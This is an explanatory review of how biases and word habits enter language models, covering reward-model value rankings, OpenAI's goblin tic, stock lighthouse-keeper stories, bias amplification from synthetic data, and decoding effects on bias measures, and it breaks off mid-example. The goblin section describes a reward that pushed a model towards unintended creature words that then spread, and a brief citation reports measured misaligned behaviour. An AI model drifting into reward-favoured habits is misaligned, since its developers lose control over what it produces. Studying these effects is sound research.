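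Two reward models from the same developer were trained on the same preference data, but the Gemma-based one ranked "LOVE" first and the Llama-based one ranked "freedom" first. Both ranked some words for minority groups, such as "blacks" or "homosexuals", near the bottom. The researchers suspect that the labels caused this, because such words occur disproportionately in answers that raters rejected as unsafe.

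At that point there was only weak evidence that the base model had a general effect. Across ten leading reward models, the choice of base model explained 27% of the variance in how similar their rankings were. Most of that effect disappeared once the analysis included each model's position on RewardBench, a leaderboard for reward models.

### Agency and communion

The 2026 study used the same ten models, four based on Gemma and six on Llama, but measured whole groups of words. Its main word list was the Big Two dictionary, which psychologists developed to measure concern with agency and communion in a text. Agency is pursuing one's own goals ("success", "ability"), and communion is forming and keeping relationships ("love", "friendship"). The psychologists validated the dictionary, which for such lists means checking that word counts agree with other evidence, such as experiments or people's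 self-descriptions. Many entries are only the beginnings of words, so Christian and colleagues completed them by hand, because automatic completion would have turned "win" into "winter". This gave 963 words, and the researchers tested the models on the 162 nouns.

Each model received 54 questions. Half asked for the best thing and half for the worst, and each half combined three adjectives, three endings such as "ever" or "in the world", and three ways of requesting one word. Because these are two questions in 27 wordings each, they test whether the result depends on phrasing, not whether it extends to other subjects.

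In rankings of the best thing, Llama-based models placed agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. In rankings of the worst thing, both differences reversed. The effect sizes (Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) were 0.40 to 0.43. If ranks are normally distributed, a *d* of 0.4 means that a random draw from the higher group ranks above one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

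Each model family's bias here is relative to the other family. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens of the Llama-based models included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, so even these models favoured communion words over agency words. The Gemma-based models had five communion words and no agency words. The study has no human baseline for this balance, so it cannot show which family is closer to what people value.

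A second dictionary covers five moral concerns. When the question asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same models also ranked the words higher when the question asked for the worst thing. A model that ranks "loyalty" highly as an answer to both questions may just favour the word. The differences for agency and communion reversed between the two questions, which is better evidence that the models connect those words with good and bad.

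The ten models are a poor sample for isolating the base model's effect. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, and none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion, so a difference between the two families could be due to size. The models are also not independent. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data.

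### Tracing the difference to the language models

If the reward models inherited the difference from the language models they were built on, those language models should differ too. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 agency and communion nouns that are single tokens in both vocabularies. Both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained versions differed in the same way as the reward models, so instruction tuning cannot be the only source.

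The researchers then looked for the largest differences across the whole shared vocabulary, about 85,500 tokens. They used the formula for the end point of preference training, $\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$, in reverse. If $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are any two models, one can ask what reward would turn the first into the second:

$$r_{1 \to 2}(y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi_2(y)}{\pi_1(y)} + c.$$

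This is an implicit reward. The formula describes the difference between the two models as if Llama had been trained from Gemma, although it was not. The constant $c$ is the same for every answer to a given question, so it does not affect the ranking.

In practice, words that neither model would ever say dominate this ranking. Suppose that Gemma gives some fragment of computer code a probability of $10^{-20}$ and Llama gives it $10^{-12}$. The logarithm of the ratio is 18.4. If Gemma answers "Freedom" 10% of the time and Llama 50%, the logarithm is only 1.6, although this is the difference a user would notice. The researchers therefore weighted each log ratio by the average of the two probabilities, $p$ for the first model and $q$ for the second:

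$$\text{MWLR} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)(\ln q - \ln p).$$

"Freedom" now scores 0.48 and the code fragment about $10^{-11}$.

To check the weighted score, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", then compared it with the original. When the question was formatted as in training, the score ranked all ten words highest. One other measure did equally well in the tests, but the researchers preferred the weighted score because swapping the two models only reverses its ranking.

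For the change from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" scored highest of all tokens and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting mark for bold text. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion), so size is unlikely to explain the difference between the families.

The gap between the two words nearly always grew with model size, but this does not necessarily mean that larger models have stronger values. The weighting gives the largest scores to answers that at least one model often gives, so the gap also grows if larger models give a single word more consistently. The weighted score shows which answers differ most in practice, but it is no longer the reward that would turn one model into the other.

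### Training on identical labels

For a more controlled comparison, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They trained both on the same labels, in two passes, with the same settings. The labels came from two separate collections. Skywork has about 77,000 pairs, and Unified Feedback has about 850,000, from which the team took four smaller sets. The table also includes two reward models that other researchers had trained with a different method.

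| Preference data | Pairs | Difference between Llama and Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Unified Feedback | 13,000, 27,000 and 53,000 | Present, and generally smaller with more data |
| Skywork | 77,000 | Narrowed early, then remained |
| Unified Feedback | 106,000 | Mostly overcome |
| Existing models: mixed data, then Skywork | 632,000 plus Skywork | Still large |

In the Skywork runs, the team saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps. The gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four copies and then stayed roughly constant until training ended at step 9,578. The labels moved them towards each other. The Gemma-based model's scores rose for agency words such as "choice" and fell for communion words such as "neighbors", while the Llama-based model's scores rose for "families" and fell for "decision".

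The number of labels affected the difference between Llama and Gemma, but the collection they came from mattered little. The researchers estimate that about 100,000 pairs are needed to mitigate the difference. This weakens their broader conclusion that preference training cannot readily overcome such biases, because developers now use far more labels. The models in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, for example, were trained on 26 million pairs. Nobody has tested whether the difference persists at that scale.

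Two results suggest that more training pairs alone may not remove these differences. In an exploratory extension, a reward model based on Qwen2.5 3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one. Its gap from the others did not narrow during training on Skywork and remained after 106,000 pairs of Unified Feedback. The two existing reward models in the table still differed after more than 630,000 pairs, but their design may explain this. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) describes how such models keep the language model's output layer alongside the new scoring layer. An added penalty preserves the ability to generate text and may also preserve old preferences.

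The team's settings may also have favoured persistence. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. Their learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, was a twentieth of the one they used to teach Gemma the authority words. They also trained only one reward model for each combination of base model and dataset, so the variation between random seeds is unknown.

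### Why the labels leave room for the base model

A reward model is trained only to fit the labelled pairs, normally with no penalty for moving away from the base model. If enough pairs compared answers about love with answers about freedom, two reward models that fitted those labels well would have to agree on such comparisons, even if they started from different base models. Both models can fit the data and still differ on questions that few labels cover.

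The Skywork data seems to leave this question almost entirely open. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes a first version with 81,973 pairs, whose answers average 527 tokens. Another reward model, ArmoRM, labelled 73% of the pairs, and nearly two-thirds of those were about maths or programming. Humans labelled 17%. Labels on maths solutions carry little information about how to rank "love" and "freedom". The gap may therefore persist because the labels barely covered these values, rather than because the base model's rankings are hard to change.

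ArmoRM is built on Llama 3 and is one of the ten models in the main comparison, so much of this "human preference" data records the choices of a Llama-based model. This could have pushed the Gemma-based model towards agency, but it would not explain why the Llama-based model moved towards communion.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) found that preference training usually did little to change the stances a language model had learned in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), because the chosen and rejected answers in ordinary preference data expressed nearly identical values. Preference training could change the model's stances when the pairs were built to differ clearly in values. There were exceptions even with ordinary data, including one algorithm that raised the average probability of a supportive answer on climate change by 0.27.

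DPO also ties a language model to the model it started from, a constraint that reward models lack. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used SFT to make copies of Llama 3.1 8B favour Democrats' or Republicans' survey answers to different degrees. DPO on an evenly split set of opinions then left each copy close to its earlier preference, while a second round of SFT on a roughly even set removed that preference. The formulas predict both results. The SFT loss is lowest when the model matches the 50/50 split in the data. Evenly split preference labels give both answers the same reward, so $\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$ keeps their relative probabilities unchanged.

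A bias from pretraining can therefore enter an assistant twice, through the assistant's starting probabilities $\pi_0$ and through the reward $r$. Suppose a model answers "love" 60% of the time and "freedom" 40%, and a reward model from the same family scores "love" 0.1 higher. With $\beta = 0.1$, training would in theory shift the split to 80% "love" and 20% "freedom".

### Beyond one-word answers

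Christian and colleagues did not train a language model on any of these rewards, so the effect on an assistant's answers is an inference from the words the reward models score highest. Most of their evidence concerns single tokens, while assistants mostly write paragraphs. The 2025 study also searched for high-scoring answers of several tokens and found similar patterns. The follow-up paper describes this as preliminary evidence that the results extend to longer text.

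Two other studies found lasting differences between base models using quite different tests. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), models were given a speaker's true opinion of someone's cake or poem, from one to five stars, and chose what the speaker would tell that person. The researchers trained Qwen and Llama models on two preference datasets with two algorithms. Qwen put more weight than Llama on being informative in every combination of dataset and algorithm. The choice of dataset shifted both models, but they still differed. However, both were already instruction-tuned before this training, so the difference may not come from pretraining.

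Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, swapped the instruction data of two pretrained models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number. After tuning, models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. Both groupings were loose, scoring 0.10 for pretraining and 0.03 for instruction data on a scale where 1 means tight, separate clusters. The experiment used example answers, not preference labels, but it directly compares the effects of pretraining and instruction data.

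### From pretraining to particular documents

None of these comparisons shows which text caused the difference. Gemma and Llama differ in vocabulary, architecture and training procedure as well as corpus, and neither Google nor Meta has published its corpus. The cause could simply be how often "freedom" and "love" appear in answers to similar questions. The 2025 study found that reward models tend to score frequent words higher, in some cases even after allowing for how positive the words are.

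Finding the cause of these differences would require pretraining otherwise identical models on different text. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment for another trait, misaligned behaviour, using models with 6.9 billion parameters. Adding more synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems cut a measure of misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened this effect but did not remove it.

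The subject of later training can affect how well a model keeps its earlier values. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) started from a Llama 3.1 8B model that had learned compassion for animals from synthetic documents. Further training on general helpfulness weakened that compassion, while training on programming preserved it. If reward models behave similarly, 100,000 labels about everyday advice could change their values more than the same number about maths and code.

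## Goblins and lighthouse keepers, rare words that became model habits

Next-token training teaches a model to match the word frequencies in its corpus, so a word that is rare in the corpus should also be rare in the model's outputs. Two investigations from the spring of 2026 looked at apparent exceptions. OpenAI examined why its models kept mentioning goblins, and two researchers at Cornell University examined why models from four developers write so many stories about lighthouse keepers. In both cases, the evidence suggests that the habit came from post-training.

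### Goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025, users complained that the newly launched GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), a safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not seem alarming at the time. A word can still be rare after a 175% rise, for example if it goes from 4 uses per 100,000 answers to 11.

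The rise was larger with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that the words clustered in responses from "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so there were about 78 times as many mentions per response with this personality as without it. OpenAI reasoned that a trend picked up from the internet would have spread more evenly.

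The habit came partly from the Nerdy system prompt, which asked for playful language and told the model to acknowledge the world's strangeness. To find the rest of the explanation, the company used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with creature words higher, in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

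That percentage shows how often the reward favoured creature words, but not by how much. Even a modest difference can make a rare word much more common. Suppose answers with creature words score 0.2 higher than otherwise identical answers, and the penalty for moving away from the starting model has strength $\beta = 0.1$. In theory, training then multiplies the odds of a creature word by $e^{0.2/0.1}$, or about 7.4, so a word found in 0.1% of answers would appear in about 0.7%. These numbers are invented because OpenAI has not published the size of the difference or the penalty.

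### How the habit spread beyond the Nerdy prompt

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, but creature words also became more common without the prompt. OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared in both cases during training and found that the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

This could be because the model scores tokens with the same parameters in every context. If training raises the score of "goblin" by $\delta$ everywhere, it multiplies the word's odds by $e^{\delta}$. A change that doubled the rate from 1% to 2% under the Nerdy prompt would also double it from 0.01% to 0.02% elsewhere. OpenAI did not test this explanation.

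A training prompt can sometimes confine a habit to the condition in which the model learned it. In one experiment in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on answers that were both in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt asked for Spanish, the model learned to write in capitals by default but not to answer in Spanish, presumably because it could fit the Spanish examples by following the prompt. By the same logic, the goblin habit could spread beyond the Nerdy prompt because that prompt asked for playfulness but not for goblins in particular. The comparison is loose because the Qwen model learned from example answers, not from rewards.

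Researchers have begun to model how such traits spread. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Such measurements would let researchers test explanations that have so far been mostly qualitative, including OpenAI's explanation of how the goblins spread.

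Reinforcement learning can also produce odd wording without rewarding it. Koller (2026) proved in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that rewards based on automatic checks permit unlimited drift in the language of a model's written reasoning, whereas supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does not. SFT penalises every token that departs from the example text, while a check on the final answer does not assess the wording that led to it. In the goblin case, by contrast, a reward favoured the words directly.

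GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it used creature words even more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop. The reward made the words more common in the model's answers, some of those answers became SFT examples, and training on them made the words more common still. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

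Repetition of this kind can quickly make a rare word common. If each new model started from the previous model's rate and was trained with the same hypothetical reward, the share of answers containing a creature word would rise from 0.1% to 0.7%, then 5%, then 29%.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the company added an instruction to the model's Codex prompt to suppress mentions of goblins. Retiring the personality would cut mentions by about two thirds without any change to the model, because fewer answers would use the Nerdy prompt. The fall in mentions after March is therefore weak evidence about what caused the habit. Training one model without the reward and another without the recycled answers would be a better test, but OpenAI reports no such comparison.

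### Elias, the lighthouse keeper

For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) gave four models five versions of the request "Write a story", 1,000 times each. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 Mini and a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3. Of the 20,000 stories, 51.2% contained the word "lighthouse", 48.1% "keeper" and 26.5% the name "Elias". Claude titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

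The researchers then chose 11 words to cover as many stories as possible: the names Elias, Mara and Elara, the occupations keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor, and the location lighthouse. At least one of them appeared in 88.3% of the stories. That figure is high partly because the researchers chose the words from the same stories. But human writers use these words far less. The counts for the individual words imply that at most 1.4% of 272,600 stories from a Reddit writing forum contain any of them.

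Hamilton and Mimno report little difference between the models, which is true of the list as a whole but not of individual words. The models are more alike in writing about a lighthouse than in what they name its keeper. Gemini used "Elias" 10,752 times per million words and Claude only 9 times. GPT-5.4 Mini used "Mara" 10,718 times per million words, while Gemini hardly used it.

### The search through Olmo 3's training data

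Of the four models, only Olmo 3 has public training data. Hamilton and Mimno compared the generated stories with 2,700 contemporary novels, with fiction from Olmo 3's pretraining corpus and with the 78,958 stories in its post-training data. They used a classifier to separate fiction from other text. The table gives uses per million words, and its first column of figures covers Olmo 3's own stories.

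| Word | Olmo 3's stories | Novels | Pretraining fiction | Post-training fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elara | 6,626 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| Elias | 893 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Mara | 85 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| keeper | 714 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| librarian | 304 | 5.3 | 5.9 | 11.5 |
| lighthouse | 1,959 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

Post-training data is a plausible source for the names. "Elara" is almost absent from novels but 90 times as common in post-training fiction as in pretraining fiction, and the three names rank in the same order by frequency in the post-training data as in Olmo 3's stories. The lighthouse is harder to explain, because the word is only about twice as common in post-training fiction as in pretraining fiction, yet Olmo 3 uses it 194 times as often as the stories in its post-training data do.

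The share of stories with at least one of the 11 words rises from stage to stage:

| Stage | Stories | With a core word | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68,674 | 2,092 | 3.0% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 6,876 | 548 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 370 | 10.9% |

The paper puts the total at 3,053 stories, or 3.9%, slightly more than the sum of the three stages. The later stages have higher rates, but SFT supplies most of the stories with a core word. Rates also differ by source. The share was 2.6% in stories derived from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and 20.4% in those from a set of instructions with several constraints.

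Other models wrote much of this text, including the ChatGPT answers in WildChat, so models trained on it after pretraining may have picked up a habit that earlier models already had. This could also help explain why models from four developers use the same words. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that all four developers probably used the same preference data, but outsiders cannot check this for the three commercial models.

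None of the measured shares comes close to 88.3%, so something must have amplified the pattern. The researchers speculate that post-training teaches models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content. Both are common in Olmo 3's post-training stories, many of which are fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons. Generic stories about lighthouse keepers would be among the safe options that remain.

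Avoidance alone is unlikely to explain how often the core words appear. Suppose the model picked at random among the stories it had not learned to avoid. For 88.3% of those stories to contain a core word, it would have to avoid all but about 400 of the nearly 76,000 stories without one. Raters' preference for familiar text could also contribute.

The low overall share may also be the wrong comparison. Fan fiction usually answers a request that names its characters, which "Write a story" does not. The relevant share for Olmo 3's answer is how often the core words occur in replies to similarly open requests, and it could be far above 3.9%. Hamilton and Mimno say they saw similar behaviour with more complex prompts, but their experiment covers only simple ones.

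In the preference data, the researchers counted lighthouses only in the accepted answers. The data is public, so the rejected answers could be counted too. If they mention lighthouses just as often, DPO would not have directly trained the model to favour lighthouses.

### How far each trace goes

OpenAI's trace is the stronger of the two because the company could inspect the training reward. It found that the reward favoured answers with creature words over other answers to the same task, and that these words became more common as training with that reward continued. Hamilton and Mimno had only the training text. They found where the words are unusually frequent, but not why a small share of the stories in that text became most of the output. However, anyone can repeat their search, but only OpenAI can verify its goblin figures.

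Nobody has retrained Olmo 3 without the 3,053 stories, so *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) goes too far in saying that the lighthouse study traced the pattern end to end, back to its source documents. The paper's own experiments suggest that if Elias disappeared, another stock character might take his place.

### New favourites after a ban

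Mozo Quesada and colleagues generated 44,782 stories with 20 models in English, Spanish, French and German. Most of the prompts supplied five pictograms that the story had to include, so the repetition they found cannot be due only to empty requests. They measured it as the probability that two characters drawn at random have the same name. If name $i$ occurs $c_i$ times among $N$ characters, this is

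$$\frac{\sum_i c_i (c_i - 1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

Without any special instructions, the average was 7.3%, and a typical model used its most common name for more than a fifth of its named characters. Popularity among real parents does not explain which names the models used. In French, 16.6% of generated characters were called Leo, compared with 0.7% of births in the civil registry. In the other three languages, none of the models' five most common names was among the five most common in the registry.

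Telling each model not to use its 20 most-used names reduced the probability of a match to about 1.6%. Nearly all of the remaining repetition came from other names the models had started to overuse. Gemma 3 used "Hemlock" 44 times, and a version of it trained to avoid overused phrases used "Fitzwilliam" 51 times. By the researchers' own figures, the ban removed more than three quarters of the repetition, although they conclude that bans displace it instead of removing it.

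The bans also made the names less realistic. The share of characters with a name found in the civil registry fell from 52.2% to 20.2% in English and from 42.7% to 8.7% in German. The oddest result came from Llama 3.3 70B, which had rarely named its characters but called 78 of them "Zorvath" after receiving a list of names to avoid. A general instruction to avoid clichéd names did not help on average.

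The most effective method tracked how often each name had been used. The model wrote a story with placeholders and proposed five sets of names, each with a probability. A program then chose the most probable set in which no name belonged to more than 2% of characters, either in the model's earlier stories or in the current run. If no set qualified, the program chose the one with the least-used names. The probability of a match fell to 0.4%, but the method used 3.3 times the usual number of tokens.

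The results suggest that a model's tendency to favour a few names may have a different cause from its choice of those names. The name "Elara" may come from training documents, while some other part of training makes the model reuse a few names. If so, filtering out one word would do little to make the model's names more varied.

### Training on a model's own outputs

Training a model on another model's output does not necessarily amplify a bias. If a developer samples the text at the first model's own probabilities, a word's expected share stays the same. But rare items can disappear by chance. A name that appears in one story in 10,000 has a 37% probability of being absent from a sample of 10,000 stories, and a model trained only on that sample would have no examples of it. Researchers call the resulting loss of rare content and quality "model collapse".

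In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) used simulations to show that bias can also intensify without sampling errors, so a larger sample would not necessarily prevent it. They also trained GPT-2 repeatedly on synthetic text, and its continuations of political sentences leaned further to the right over time. The shift continued even when they applied remedies that reduced model collapse. GPT-2 is an old, small model, and its drift to the right does not predict the direction for current assistants, which mostly lean left.

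Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, ran a similar experiment on gender and occupation. They first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, on 27,752 human-written biographies spread evenly over 28 professions. The model then produced synthetic biographies, either by continuing the first 30 tokens of a real one or by writing a new one after seeing three real examples. The researchers trained on the results and repeated the process for five rounds. In some runs they kept training the same model, and in others they restarted each round from an earlier checkpoint.

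To measure bias, they had the model read real biographies and choose between the correct profession and a related one, such as nurse and physician. If $a_{c,m}$ and $a_{c,f}$ are its accuracies on men and women in profession $c$, the gender gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{28} \sum_{c} (a_{c,m} - a_{c,f})^2}.$$

The gap was 13.2 points after training on the human biographies. It then developed as follows.

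| Further training | First round | Highest | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations, same model | 15.8 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| New biographies, same model | 16.4 | 18.8 | 13.5 |
| Continuations, restarted model | 17.5 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| New biographies, restarted model | 16.4 | 19.7 | 18.9 |
| Human biographies only | 12.6 | 12.6 | 12.6 |

The human-only control separates the effect of synthetic text from that of repeated training. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 42.1% to 34.6% in the control and to 32.1% in the run that repeatedly trained one model on its own continuations. Most of that loss came from repeated training on short biographies. The gender gap grew only with synthetic text, so repeated training did not cause this. The gap began growing in the first round, before MMLU accuracy had changed much, which is why Proskurina and colleagues call fairness collapse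 an early warning sign.

When one model repeatedly trained on its own new biographies, the gap rose for two rounds and then fell almost to where it had started. By then the model's MMLU accuracy was 24.6%, about what guessing would give, so the smaller gap does not show that the model had improved.

A few professions also account for much of the result. In the run with the 19.4-point gap, attorneys, nurses and pastors contributed 57% of the sum of squared differences. The model's recognition gap against male nurses grew from 9 to 43 points, and its gap against female attorneys grew from 21 to 49. But the share of stereotyped choices on the gender pairs in CrowS-Pairs fell slightly, from 57.8% to 55.6%. The researchers report no repeats with other random seeds, so some of the round-to-round changes may be noise.

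Each round of these runs used only newly generated biographies, although nearly half the text in the continuations was still human-written. Developers, in contrast, normally mix synthetic text with a large amount of human text. Proskurina and colleagues cite earlier findings that enough human data can prevent model collapse. It is unknown whether human data would also stop the gender gap from growing, but bias persisted in Wang and colleagues' experiments, which is a reason not to assume it would.

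## How the choice of the next word changes a bias

Suppose that a model reads a message and gives the label "anger" a probability of 0.45, "sadness" 0.30 and "joy" 0.25. The labels it produces over many such messages depend on the decoding procedure:

| Decoding | Anger | Sadness | Joy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 50% | 28% | 22% |
| Top-p at 0.7 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
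| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Temperature 0.7 raises each probability to the power 1/0.7 before rescaling. Top-p sampling drops joy because anger and sadness together already reach 0.75.

Greedy decoding would label all 1,000 such messages as anger, although the model's probabilities imply about 450 cases. If those probabilities are accurate, greedy decoding is still the best procedure for getting individual labels right, because it is correct 45% of the time, compared with 35.5% for plain sampling ($0.45^2 + 0.30^2 + 0.25^2$). A developer who chooses greedy decoding for its accuracy therefore also gets a large decoding bias towards anger, relative to the model's probabilities.

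Some papers use the phrase "decoding bias" in an unrelated sense, where "decoding" means detecting or deciphering a bias.

### Early experiments

The first studies, from 2021 and 2022, kept a model fixed, changed the decoding procedure and measured how the text about different groups changed. Most of the models were small and had no post-training, so the results are weak evidence about current assistants, but measuring bias in those assistants raises the same problems.

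*Societal Biases in Language Generation* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2021) compared four procedures for generating text with GPT, GPT-2 and XLNet, each with 110 to 117 million parameters. The procedures were greedy decoding, beam search, top-k sampling ($k = 40$, temperature 0.7) and top-p sampling ($p = 0.95$). Beam search kept the 16 most probable partial texts at every step and finally picked the most probable complete one.

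To compare top-k and top-p sampling, researchers generated 1,000 continuations per group from prompts such as "The Black person was known for". A classifier then scored each text for regard, meaning how favourably it portrays the group. With top-k sampling, 35% of GPT-2's texts about Black people and 24% of those about white people were negative. Top-p sampling raised these figures to 46% and 36%, but narrowed the gap in average regard from 0.23 to 0.17 on a scale from −1 to +1.

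Another of their measures gave a different ranking. They filled templates such as "People from [country] are" with different countries, occupations or names, generated one continuation for each and compared the sentiment. For GPT-2, the average difference was 0.19 with greedy decoding and beam search, 0.32 with top-k and 0.36 with top-p, so the two procedures without randomness looked fairest. But they also produced the least varied text, and empty, repetitive text has little sentiment that could differ between groups. GPT-2 used 845 different words with beam search and 3,443 with top-p sampling. One beam-search text described a Black person as "known for his blackness, but he was also known for his blackness".

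This measure also partly reflects randomness. Suppose a continuation's sentiment is equally likely to be 0 or 0.6, whichever country the prompt names. Two continuations will then differ by 0.6 half the time, so the average difference will be 0.3 even though the model treats all countries alike. Sheng and colleagues recognised that diversity was confounding their results and asked whether bias measures should depend on it.

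Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness*, varied the settings much more finely. They tested GPT-2 and the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo with nine values of $p$, ten of $k$ and six temperatures, generating 100 texts per prompt at each setting. More diverse text was also more negative, with correlations above 0.83 on one set of prompts and above 0.90 on the other. Garbled text probably did not cause this result by confusing the classifiers, because randomly swapping 10% of the words in good sentences changed the share with negative regard only from 23.9% to 23.7%.

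The gaps between groups shrank as the text became more diverse, because text about the favoured group became more negative faster. In GPT-2, raising the temperature increased the share of texts with negative regard from 15.6% to 28.1% for women and from 26.6% to 32.9% for men, so the gap fell from 11.0 to 4.8 points. In GPT-Neo, raising $p$ increased the share from 14.2% to 34.9% for Christians and from 37.6% to 45.5% for atheists.

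Sometimes the favoured group changed. GPT-2's texts were more favourable to Christians than to Muslims on one side of $p \approx 0.65$, and more favourable to Muslims on the other. Two researchers who tested the model at different values of $p$ could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about which religion it disfavours.

Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, found similar reversals with other choices. They divided the average toxicity of texts about women by that of texts about men. When GPT-2 added ten tokens to each prompt, its texts were more toxic about men at a temperature of 0.6 and about women at 1.0. The ratio also changed with the number of new tokens. Going from ten to 50 raised it from 1.07 to 1.43 on one set of prompts but lowered it slightly, from 1.27 to 1.23, on another.

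The choice of classifier could matter even more than decoding. At one setting for GPT-3, the ratio was 1.83 with one toxicity classifier and 0.85 with another. Some of the ratios may be unstable because they divide by a very small number. GPT-2's texts about Sikhism scored 18 times as toxic as those about Hinduism when the model generated ten new tokens, but 3.8 times as toxic when it generated 40. Akyürek and colleagues recommend reporting results for several prompt sets, classifiers and decoding settings side by side.

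Das and Balke (2022), in *Quantifying Bias from Decoding Techniques in Natural Language Generation*, examined toxicity and sentiment across the whole range of decoding settings, together with human ratings of the text's quality. They note that a random decoder can affect, in either direction, the words that carry a bias, and they argue that researchers need to test for bias when a model generates text.

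### Why the results point in different directions

Decoding settings mostly change how often improbable words appear, and such words include both insults and mentions of rare groups. Suppose that a model must choose between a neutral word and an insult, and that the insult has a probability of 15% after a prompt about group A and 5% after a prompt about group B. The four procedures give these rates of insults:

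| Decoding | Group A | Group B | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 15% | 5% | 10 points | 3 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.0% | 0.3% | 2.7 points | 11 |
| Top-p at 0.9 | 15% | 0% | 15 points | undefined |
| Greedy | 0% | 0% | 0 points | undefined |

Lowering the temperature makes insults rarer for both groups. The difference between the groups' insult rates shrinks to about a quarter of its size, but the ratio between the rates more than triples. A researcher who reports the difference would conclude that the lower temperature reduced the bias, while one who reports the ratio would conclude that the lower temperature increased it.

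Top-p sampling removes the insult only for group B, where the neutral word already has a probability of 95%. The text becomes less negative overall but more unequal between the groups. Dhamala and colleagues saw the same effect in reverse when they raised $p$. Negative text increased for every group, but most for the groups that had started with the least.

None of these measures counts who appears in the text. If a model gives "she" a probability of 0.85 after a sentence about a nurse, "he" 0.10 and "they" 0.05, top-p sampling at 0.9 never picks "they". A count of pronouns would detect this omission but not the insults, and a sentiment score wouldn't detect the omission. Cutting off improbable words can therefore make text less insulting but also less inclusive.

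### How small rescalings add up over a sentence

Decoding can also change the relative probabilities of sentences that remain possible after unlikely words are removed. Top-k, top-p and temperature sampling rescale the next-word probabilities at every step so that they sum to 1. *Local Normalization Distortion and the Thermodynamic Formalism of Decoding Strategies* (Kempton and Burrell, 2025) analyses how this rescaling affects the probability of a whole text.

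Their example adds two words to "The cat sat on", using top-k sampling with $k = 2$:

1. The model gives "the" a probability of 0.3 and "a" 0.1. Top-k sampling discards all other words, which together have 0.6.
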